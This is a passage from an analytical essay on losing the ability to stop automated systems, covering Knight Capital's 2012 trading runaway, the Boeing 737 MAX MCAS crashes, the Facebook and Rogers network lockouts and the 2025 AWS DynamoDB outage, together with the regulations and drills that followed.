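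Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, its order router, when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC gives no minute-by-minute timings, but if Knight took five minutes to recognise the problem and one to disconnect the router, it lost about $400 million in the other 39 minutes of the 45-minute incident. A faster off switch could then have saved at most the $10 million lost in the final minute, whereas an instruction to disconnect the router before diagnosing the fault could have saved most of the total.

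Disconnecting a router that handled about 1% of US share trading would have been a major step, and the staff had poor information about how serious the problem was. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

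Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so every five minutes of further investigation cost about $50 million. Someone who could see that rate of loss would have had little reason to wait.

### The limit that stopped nothing

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, but exceeding it had no automatic effect. By the end, the firm's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so they had grown by an average of $2.5 million a second. The table shows what might have happened if exceeding a limit had triggered an automatic halt.

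| Limit on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| No automatic halt, as happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These estimates assume that the positions grew steadily, that the loss was proportional to their size, and that the halt was instant. In practice, each second of delay would have added about $170,000 to the loss. The positions probably grew more slowly while only one server was affected, but that would change the estimated times more than the estimated losses. An automatic halt based on exposure, the amount a firm has at risk, limits the damage even when a system speeds up.

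An automatic halt at $2 million might have fired too often, since the account held several kinds of positions at a very busy firm. After enough needless halts, someone would have been tempted to raise the limit or disconnect the halt, much as the Taum Sauk staff raised their probes. But Knight could have set the limit a hundred times higher and still avoided about 97% of the loss.

Knight also had a price check that rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best available quote. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders involved were of this kind.

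### One drifted stop and one missing stop

Power Peg's count, a stop condition that had once worked, fits the description of drift fairly well. Leaving unused code in place, moving a useful function and reusing an old flag were all understandable choices, but together they allowed live orders to reach a program that could not stop. However, only the 2005 change disabled the count, and the final step, missing a server, was a mistake. The count was also meant to end each order normally, not to serve as an emergency stop.

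The missing automatic halt is a case of omission. The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide capital limit linked to a control that would block further orders. It describes no earlier halt that Knight had removed, though its findings cover only the period from July 2011. The idea was familiar at Knight, because one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit and loss limits.

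The missing exposure limit seems to me to matter more than the drift. A second technician might have caught the missed server, as the SEC points out, and a retest in 2005 might have revealed the broken count. Either discovery would have prevented this failure. An exposure limit would have contained it, along with many other faults that nobody had thought of.

Knight had several chances to notice the gap. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a test-data check to its disaster-recovery list, but did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

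Knight's compliance review could not have found the gap either, because staff mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that these worked as intended. Proof tests have the same limitation, since they can show that an existing stop is broken but not that a necessary one is missing. To find a missing stop, the reviewers would have had to start with the ways SMARS could fail and ask what would halt it in each case.

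The SEC's findings point more clearly to poor procedures than to the pursuit of speed as the reason SMARS lacked these checks. The SEC does not report that Knight left them out to save time. Comparing orders in and out would probably have added little delay, since Power Peg itself had once kept such a count. Latency may have discouraged a firm-wide limit, which is harder to check quickly because it has to combine positions from many systems. Speed plainly increased the damage, because a person making the same mistake by hand could not have made 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

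### What regulators require now

Rule 15c3-5 still governs US brokers, although the SEC (2026) has included it in a list of rules it proposes to amend. The EU has more detailed requirements in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), generally known as RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Several of them correspond closely to what went wrong at Knight:

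| Problem at Knight | Requirement in RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation of the new code | A person designated by senior management reviews each material change beforehand |
| The monitoring tool raised no alerts and fell behind | Alerts appear within five seconds, and yearly tests use twice the highest volume of the past six months |
| Staff could not tell where the positions came from | The firm can trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client |
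| SMARS kept repeating its orders | A set number of repeated executions disables the system until a designated person re-enables it |
| No firm-wide limit blocked orders | The firm automatically blocks orders that threaten its own risk limits |
| Technicians had no guidance on disconnecting | The firm documents how to use its kill functionality and shut down its algorithms |

The "kill functionality" in RTS 6 is the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders at once.

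Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight by itself, because it does not reverse completed trades and Power Peg would have kept sending new orders. The limit on repeated executions would have been more useful, because it stops the program itself without anyone having to diagnose the problem first. The program then stays off until someone decides to restart it, even if people hesitate, whereas at Knight the trading continued until someone acted.

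RTS 6 also requires a yearly self-assessment. The firm's risk managers write a report on its algorithms, controls and continuity plans, internal auditors examine it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. The self-assessment includes testing whether the firm's controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy trading. These tests must not affect the live system. That is sensible, but a test on separate machines could easily have missed Knight's fault, which was a difference between one live server and the other seven.

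### Whether firms comply

Recent reviews suggest that most firms now have the required checks but do not always manage them well. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed ten trading firms against RTS 6 and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade checks. At many of them, an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's servers. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

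The weaknesses were mostly in documentation and responsibility. Some firms had out-of-date policies or no formal procedure for deploying algorithms, and some left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments. In some cases it was unclear who was responsible for the checks. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025) reports that the FCA required formal assurances of progress from two firms.

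These paperwork problems matter, and Knight had them too. The written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong, so its reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. The FCA's findings are limited as evidence about stopping, because it relied mainly on the firms' own documents, data and meetings, and published nothing on how quickly any of them could halt their trading.

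A sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 prompted ESMA to coordinate a wider review across the EU in 2024. The review found that most firms had built checks into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives non-binding guidance in response.

Some of this guidance addresses the type of fault Knight had. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops. Limits on the size of each child order are not enough, and would probably have let through Knight's trades, which averaged only about 100 shares each. ESMA also expects firms to set some limits that traders cannot override, and to record how often each check blocks an order. Firms could use those records to find the checks that cause nuisance trips before anyone is tempted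 to weaken them.

ESMA also notes in the briefing that the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, so the Act's requirement for a stop button does not apply to trading systems that use AI. These systems still need the kill functionality in RTS 6, and ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting a system after retraining its machine-learning components.

ESMA recommends the same after any change to kill-switch logic, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Heeding that warning depends on recognising which changes matter, and the FCA found that some firms had not clearly documented what counts as a material change. In 2005, Knight's programmers could easily have thought that moving a counter out of a function unused for two years was a minor change.

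## The Boeing 737 MAX, where automation gained authority and pilots lost ways to stop it

Unlike Knight's staff, who had no procedure for halting their order router, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a procedure for halting the aircraft's faulty automation, and one crew used it successfully. But while developing the MAX, Boeing had made the automation more powerful and removed or changed some of the ways pilots of earlier 737s could interrupt it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board the aircraft.

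### The stabiliser and the software that moved it

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. On a 737 the whole surface pivots to raise or lower the nose. Pilots use it for trim, setting it so that the aircraft flies steadily without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. For quicker changes they use the column, which moves the elevators, which are hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot overcome it.

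An electric motor moves the stabiliser on commands from software or thumb switches on the pilots' control wheels. Pilots can also move it by turning two hand wheels beside the central console, which spin whenever the stabiliser moves. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on flight 610, describes a cockpit scale that runs from 0 to about 17 units, one for each degree, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down trim.

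The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up. When the nose was high, they tended to push it higher. In one steep test turn, the control column became easier to pull, although US rules required the force to change smoothly. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.

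MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds too, because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall. The limit at these speeds was 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report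 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The limit at high speed hardly changed, according to KNKT.

The stabiliser on flight 610 was at 6.1 units when MCAS first acted. With a limit of 0.6 degrees per activation, MCAS would have needed about ten uncorrected activations to move the stabiliser to the nose-down end of its range, but with a limit of 2.5 degrees it would have needed only three.

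This is autonomy creep in conventional automation, and a similar process has since occurred in AI coding agents such as Claude Code. The larger role seemed like a modest extension of a function that Boeing had already assessed. Boeing tried unwanted low-speed activation in a simulator and rated it "minor". It kept the overall rating of "major" from earlier high-speed tests, which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

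The FAA did not examine the extension closely either. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the extension. Boeing replied to Congress that it had told regulators about the wider range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded MCAS in flight tests.

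On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew. In 2013, Boeing employees had written that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

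### How the ways to stop it changed

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop unwanted nose-down trim by pulling back on the column, because switches connected to the column cut off any trim command that opposed the column's movement. Pilots instinctively pull back when the aircraft's nose drops, so the action that stopped the trim was one they would already be taking.

MCAS could not work with that protection in place, because it was meant to trim the nose down at a high angle of attack, when a pilot would often be pulling back. Boeing therefore disabled the protection while MCAS was active.

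Boeing had earlier fitted the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker with a different version of MCAS, which pilots could stop by pulling back on the control column. It also used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation. This shows that Boeing knew how to build a more interruptible version, though it doesn't prove that the same design would have met the MAX's handling requirements.

The second change was to two cutout switches on the central console. On the previous generation, the 737 NG, one switch disabled automatic trim and the other disabled the pilots' electric trim, so a pilot could in principle turn off the software and keep using the thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch cuts all power to the trim motor. Crews lost an option that would have been valuable here, though the practical loss was limited because pilots following the NG's emergency checklist also moved both switches.

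Pilots could also interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches, but this only paused it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS started again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim back to neutral each time. If a pilot pressed the switch only briefly, some nose-down trim stayed in place, and MCAS could then add more.

### What a crew had to do

The effective way to stop the automation was to follow the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a pilot's command. The crew had to recognise the problem, hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle if they were on, move the cutout switches, and then trim with the hand wheel.

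Cutting the power left the stabiliser where it was, so if it was badly out of position, the crew needed to correct it with the thumb switches first. In a bulletin issued after the Lion Air crash, Boeing mentioned that pilots could do this but did not mention MCAS, which it described to airlines four days later.

The flight 610 data show how little time there was. In one eight-second burst, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 5.4 units to 3.4, or about 0.25 units a second. At that rate it would take ten seconds to use its full 2.5 degrees. The thumb switches were slower with the flaps up. At one point the captain needed eight seconds of trimming to recover 1.6 units, or 0.2 a second. The timing for one full activation would therefore be roughly:

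| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees | 10 seconds |
| The pilot trims it back | 12.5 seconds |
| MCAS can start again | 5 seconds later |

The best time to use the cutout switches was during those five seconds, while the aircraft was in trim. A crew that reacted after four seconds would have had only about one degree to correct.

Using the switches was costly, because the fault was in the automatic commands but the cutout also took away the pilots' electric trim. The hand wheel was a poor substitute when the stabiliser was far out of position. Pulling back on the column to keep the nose up puts an aerodynamic load on the stabiliser, which makes the wheel harder to turn. Other things being equal, the load increases with the square of the speed:

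(340 / 250)² ≈ 1.85

An aircraft flying at 340 knots instead of 250 puts about 85% more load on the mechanism. The crew could relieve the load by letting the column move forward, but the nose would then drop further, which is dangerous close to the ground. The cutout led to a safe state only if the crew used it while the trim was near the right position, or had enough height and strength to correct the trim afterwards.

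### Three flights

The same Lion Air aircraft had landed safely after MCAS activated wrongly the night before it crashed. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, number 043 to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, briefly turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew then trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight, according to KNKT's preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018). Another qualified pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, helped them.

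After landing, the crew logged disagreements between the speed and altitude instruments and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels, but they did not log the runaway trim. Engineers worked on the reported symptoms and released the aircraft, so the next crew flew with the same faulty sensor and no warning that the previous crew had needed the cutout.

As flight 610 left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an impending stall. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps two minutes later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but they had no way of knowing that. When they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS became active again.

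The crew then countered 21 activations in a little over five minutes and kept the aircraft roughly in trim. During this time the first officer was also searching for and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist and answering a stream of instructions from air traffic control. Then the captain handed him the controls. In the last minute of the recording, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for only ten. The stabiliser fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. He was pulling with up to 93 pounds of force, more than the 75 pounds the certification standard allows in tests for even a short two-handed pull.

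The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, according to Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019). They stopped the next MCAS command from moving the stabiliser. But the crew had trimmed it back only to 2.3 units, half its original setting of 4.6. The first officer tried the hand wheel and told the captain it wasn't working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying above its maximum operating speed.

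More than two and a half minutes after the cutout, the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, so someone had presumably restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed within half a minute.

| Flight | Cutout switches | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043 | Used, and left off after one attempt to restore power | The crew trimmed by hand and landed |
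| Lion Air 610 | Not used | The crew countered MCAS until the first officer's trimming fell behind |
| Ethiopian 302 | Used while far out of trim | The hand wheel failed to help, power returned and MCAS acted again |

Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the Ethiopian crash. The bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), lists the probable cause as MCAS inputs triggered by a faulty sensor reading. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, objected that the inquiry had paid too little attention to human performance. The engine power supports that objection, since slowing down would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. But to stop MCAS, pilots had to manage speed, trim and switches correctly within a minute, during several alarms, which left little room for ordinary mistakes.

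### Boeing's reasoning about pilots

Boeing's case had some basis. It expected pilots to notice unwanted trim from the spinning wheels, the changing flight path or the heavier column, and then return to level flight using the column alone or the electric trim. If the movement was continuous, it expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser. In Boeing's simulator tests of unintended activation, pilots recovered with the elevators and did not need the cutout. FAA guidance also presumed that a pilot would recognise a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds.

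The evidence for that figure was weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to such failures, and noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents. The two Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which cites the Seattle Times.

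In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway during a steep turn in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". The test showed that even a test pilot could miss the four-second target, although the steep turn meant it did not reproduce the conditions of either crash. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

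The tests also left out most of the effects a faulty sensor would have in the cockpit. In a 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated how the accompanying alarms would affect pilots' choice of checklist. The spinning trim wheels were also an ambiguous clue, because an older function, Speed Trim, routinely turns them during a climb. A message that the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed might have pointed pilots to the sensor, but it did not work on Lion Air's aircraft because a software error had tied it to an optional display that the airline had not bought.

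Simulator sessions after the Lion Air crash supported Boeing's claim that pilots had a way to stop MCAS, but contradicted its assumption that pulling on the column alone would give them enough time to find it. KNKT and its partners found that the aircraft remained controllable if pilots kept countering MCAS with the thumb switches, and that the runaway checklist solved the problem. But when pilots used only short presses, as at the end of flight 610, they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full MCAS activations without correction, one participant called the column "too heavy".

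One Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. Another wrote in June 2016 that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. Participants in a meeting two days later concluded that a redesign was unnecessary.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The first safety issues the FAA (2021) listed were MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands. According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can override with the column. Boeing also added MCAS to its manuals and pilot training.

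With the changes, MCAS should rarely force pilots to use the cutout, which still disables their electric trim. If it does, the control column should give them time to follow the checklist. Limiting how far the automation can go, as an exposure limit would have done at Knight, is often easier than making people react faster.

### Why this was mostly not drift

The weaknesses in pilots' means of stopping MCAS came from design choices that Boeing made before any airline flew the MAX. The design drifted from its original assumptions as MCAS gained authority during development, and the safety assessment was not updated to match. But the decisive increase in authority came in a single redesign, which senior managers approved at a meeting. Boeing also deliberately disabled the control column's protection, because MCAS could not work with it in place.

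After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the agency's rules. Better maintenance might have caught the sensor fault that arose in service, and a fuller log entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground. Neither would have revealed that the pilots' means of stopping the automation was inadequate, because every MAX had left the factory with the same one.

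## Facebook, October 2021, where operators were locked out by the network they had to repair

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours. Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who could at least reach their cutout switches, Facebook's engineers could not reach the routers they needed to repair, because they normally connected to them over the network that had failed.

The engineers lacked the power to intervene. They had nothing to stop, since the command that caused the outage had already done its damage, but a stop command would have had to reach the routers in the same way as the repair.

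### How one command disconnected everything

Facebook's backbone is the private fibre-optic network that connects its data centres around the world. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each can deliver traffic to.

The day after the outage, Facebook published an account by Santosh Janardhan, its vice president of infrastructure. Facebook's engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router. During one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down all its connections. The title of a talk by an engineer at the company, Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022), suggests that the command drained the routers,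 moving traffic off them as engineers do before maintenance.

Facebook had a tool that audited such commands and should have blocked this one, but a bug prevented it. The company would not tell the magazine *Communications of the ACM* more about the tool, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had decayed or had never worked for this kind of command. The magazine's article, *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, quotes the security consultant Fred Cohen, who called Facebook negligent for letting a single act have such consequences. That is a harsh verdict to reach from one blog post, but Facebook's account mentions no other safeguard that would have kept the command from affecting the whole backbone.

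An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities answer DNS queries from the rest of the internet. If one of them loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising its addresses over BGP, on the assumption that its own connection is unhealthy. That makes sense when one facility has a fault and others can take over. When the backbone went down, however, every facility lost contact at once and withdrew its routes. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, recounts that its engineers saw the DNS failure first and learned about the backbone only later.

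### From the engineer to the router

Large networks usually have some out-of-band access, a way to reach equipment that does not depend on the network being repaired. Facebook had it too. The full chain between an engineer and a router looked roughly like this:

1. An engineer decides to act. *Independent of the failed network.*
2. The engineer looks for the fault with internal tools. *Relied on the failed network*, because many of the tools needed DNS.
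3. The engineer connects to a router in the normal way. *Relied on the failed network.*
4. If that fails, the engineer connects out of band. *Failed at the same time*, for a reason Facebook does not give.
5. If that fails too, someone travels to a data centre. *Independent.*
6. That person gets through the building's security. *Slow by design.*
7. That person gains control of the router, which Facebook had made hard to modify even by hand. *Slow by design.*
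8. The router carries out the command. *Independent.*

The failure of the out-of-band access matters most because that access was meant to work during this kind of outage. Had it worked, the engineers could have begun the repair remotely. A spare route helps only if the same fault cannot block both routes. Taum Sauk's second probe was no help for the same reason, since one mistake raised both probes together.

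It is less clear how much trouble engineers had getting into the data centres. *Communications of the ACM*, citing news reports, says they could not get in. Facebook says only that activating the secure access procedures took extra time. It gives no timings for any of these steps, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the six hours each one took.

### The same loop at Rogers

Nine months later, an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about 26 hours. The best account is *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecoms regulator.

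At 4:43 in the morning, Rogers staff cleaning up router configurations deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed on. Within 15 minutes, those routers had flooded the core routers, which crashed. Rogers engineers reached and repaired equipment through a management network that ran over the same core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, so technicians had to travel to the affected sites.

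The staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, which made it hard to assemble a team. They took more than two hours to reach the operations centre. Almost five hours after the outage began, Rogers was sending out SIM cards from rival networks so people at remote sites could talk to one another.

Rogers's engineers, more than Facebook's, needed a way to stop something, because misconfigured routers were flooding the core network. Finding those routers took about 14 hours. The lockout caused only part of the delay, since Rogers had made several changes that night and its engineers first tried to undo the wrong one. But the lockout had also kept them from seeing the crashed routers' error logs, which would have helped them identify the right one.

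Xona Partners treat the shared management network as a design choice, so it was not a case of drift. But the checks on the upgrade did weaken step by step. Rogers rated the first of the seven phases as high risk and later ones as medium. The deletion came in the sixth, which an algorithm that gave credit for earlier successes rated as low risk. Rogers therefore did not require laboratory tests or senior approval for it. The earlier successes were poor evidence that the sixth phase was safe, since that phase altered something different.

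Rogers had also not set up automatic rollback, which returns a router to its previous configuration if the engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Rollback can therefore undo a mistake even when engineers cannot reach the router. Chemical plants apply the same principle when they are designed to shut down if a cable is cut. Xona Partners are unsure whether rollback would have helped with this fault. Rogers has since introduced it on part of the network.

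### Two shorter lockouts

An earlier outage involved the same circular dependency. In June 2020 engineers at the US carrier T-Mobile shut down a fibre link that they wrongly blamed for a fault in Atlanta. They recognised the mistake almost immediately, according to the *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020), by staff of the FCC, the US telecoms regulator. The shutdown had worked, but it had also disabled the paths their remote tools used to reach the link, so it had to be restored on site, which took an hour. Restoring it didn't end the outage, because a software error was still preventing phones from registering with the network, and a new wave of registration attempts spread the outage across the country.

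In 2019, a maintenance program at Google shut down the network's control plane in several locations at once instead of one. The control plane is the part of a computing system that configures and directs the parts doing the work. Google Cloud (2019) reported that engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete with other traffic on the congested network, and their backup plans included travelling to secure facilities. They stopped the program 76 minutes after it started. The stop worked, but too late, because the control plane was already down and its configuration was lost. Restoring full service took three more hours.

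Google had designed its network to keep running for a while without the control plane, and after its own outage it planned to lengthen that period. Facebook's DNS facilities instead withdrew their routes as soon as they lost contact with the data centers. Neither rule is always right, because a system that keeps running without its controllers gives them time to recover but also continues any harm it is doing.

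### Security against emergency access

Janardhan found it interesting that security measures against intruders had slowed Facebook's recovery from its own error. But he defended the measures, writing that "a tradeoff like this is worth it" because they improve security every day and slow recovery only from a rare event.

A rough calculation supports this view. *Communications of the ACM* cites an estimate that the outage cost Facebook about $60 million:

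$60 million / 6 hours = $10 million an hour

If the locked buildings and hardened routers added two hours to the outage, and an outage like this happens once in ten years, the hardening costs Facebook an average of $2 million a year in slower recoveries. It pays for itself if it prevents more than that in expected losses from break-ins, which seems likely for a company with so much personal data. The estimate excludes losses to others, such as a mattress company that could not advertise during a week-long sale.

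Strict physical security suits a system that is harmless when nobody can reach it, as Facebook's disconnected network more or less was. It is riskier when the system does harm while its operators wait outside. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a two-hour delay at that rate would have cost $1.2 billion.

Another point in Facebook's favour is that operators may not know early in an outage whether they are under attack. Rogers' chief technology officer warned two rival companies about possible cyberattacks 77 minutes after the filter's deletion, many hours before anyone found the cause. Relaxing security whenever the network failed would give intruders a reason to cause an outage.

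But this justifies the locks better than the loss of remote access. Xona Partners point out that a separate management network is easier to secure than the main one, because customers and ordinary applications usually cannot reach it. Money is often the obstacle to having one. The engineer Berisha (2020), responding to the T-Mobile report on a mailing list for network operators, wrote that he could not begin to count his battles with senior managers over funding for out-of-band access. Whether cost played any part at Facebook is unknown.

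Security measures can also block emergency access without anyone having weighed the trade-off. Meta (2022), the renamed Facebook, reported that authorisation checks had made some of its emergency tools depend on its web front end. Google once needed a power drill to recover from the failure of an internal password manager (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, 2020). A break-glass procedure, a prepared way for named people to gain emergency access or powers, can make emergency access quick without weakening everyday security, but it has to work even when the ordinary login system is down.

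### What the drills left out

Facebook had practised for disasters for years with "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. During the outage, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic once the backbone was working again could have overloaded anything from electrical systems to caches. The engineers knew from the drills how to bring the load back gradually, and they did so without another major failure.

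None of Facebook's drills had simulated the loss of the whole backbone. An engineer who practises recovering one region can still use the backbone and the tools that run on it, so the drill does not reveal that the tools fail without it. Rogers' drills also failed to expose its lack of backup phones and connections. Google had promised in 2019 to extend its own tests to catastrophic network failures, so the gap was already known.

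Meta has since built a test called BellJar, which it described in 2022. The test puts a service on machines cut off from every other Meta system, including DNS. Engineers then restore access only to the systems they believe the service needs, and follow their written recovery steps. If recovery fails, the service has a dependency that nobody had listed. Teams can repeat the test automatically before each new release.

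These tests provide the clearest evidence of drift in this case. Routine upgrades to a newer version of Python had made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Logging libraries, which only record what a program does, had become able to block the tools that manage containers, the packages in which Meta runs its software. Engineers tended to forget that DNS was a remote system, so Meta has been changing many tools to accept numerical addresses. Meta also distributes its emergency kill switches as configuration settings, so it needs another way to deliver them when the configuration system is broken. These examples show how drift could have disabled Facebook's out-of-band access in 2021, but they don't prove that it did.

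*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later case of the same problem at Meta. A faulty update made a scheduler, the program that starts and stops jobs, shut down jobs it should have left running. One of those jobs stored data the scheduler needed, so the scheduler failed too, and engineers could not reverse the update in the normal way. Only one data centre was affected, because Meta had released the update in stages. The engineers recovered with separate tools from the BellJar project, and those who run the main web servers now have to practise with these tools regularly.

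Meta's drills have also grown and now include cutting power to large regions without preparing them first. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) reports that this work exposed a flaw in how services were shut down. The signal telling services to shut down also shut down the control plane sending it, so some services never received the signal and kept running. Meta fixed this by letting the control plane ignore power-related shutdown signals, which made it harder to stop but let operators stop everything else. The account does not mention a drill that disconnects the whole backbone.

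Meta's staff kept more of their power to intervene in December 2024, when a configuration change caused routing failures in every region. *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) reports that they halted the training of machine-learning models, used a kill switch on software deployments and turned off self-healing systems that might have caused further damage. Repair was harder, because reversing the change did not restore the routing and staff had to switch equipment in the data centres off and on again.

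Mitra argues that an AI agent might have reduced that outage to a 15-minute investigation and a targeted reversal. Meta already uses such agents to investigate incidents and is beginning to let them carry out low-risk, reversible repairs under supervision. These agents query logs, deployment records and other internal systems. In an outage like the one in 2021, an agent could lose access to the same tools that the engineers did.

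## Amazon Web Services, October 2025, and redundant automation that had to be switched off by hand

During an outage in October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, repeatedly had to switch off or slow down software meant to keep the service running. Their difficulty differed from that of Facebook's engineers four years earlier, who struggled to reach the equipment they had to repair. The AWS outage began late on 19 October in the company's largest region, in northern Virginia, and lasted more than fourteen hours. Thousands of sites and apps failed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat, according to Gergely Orosz's *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025).

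### Three copies of the same updater

The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. DNS directs programs to one of DynamoDB's several hundred load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests over many servers. Software updates the DNS records as AWS adds servers and old ones break.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists them and the share of traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres. All three do the same job, so the records stay current as long as one works.

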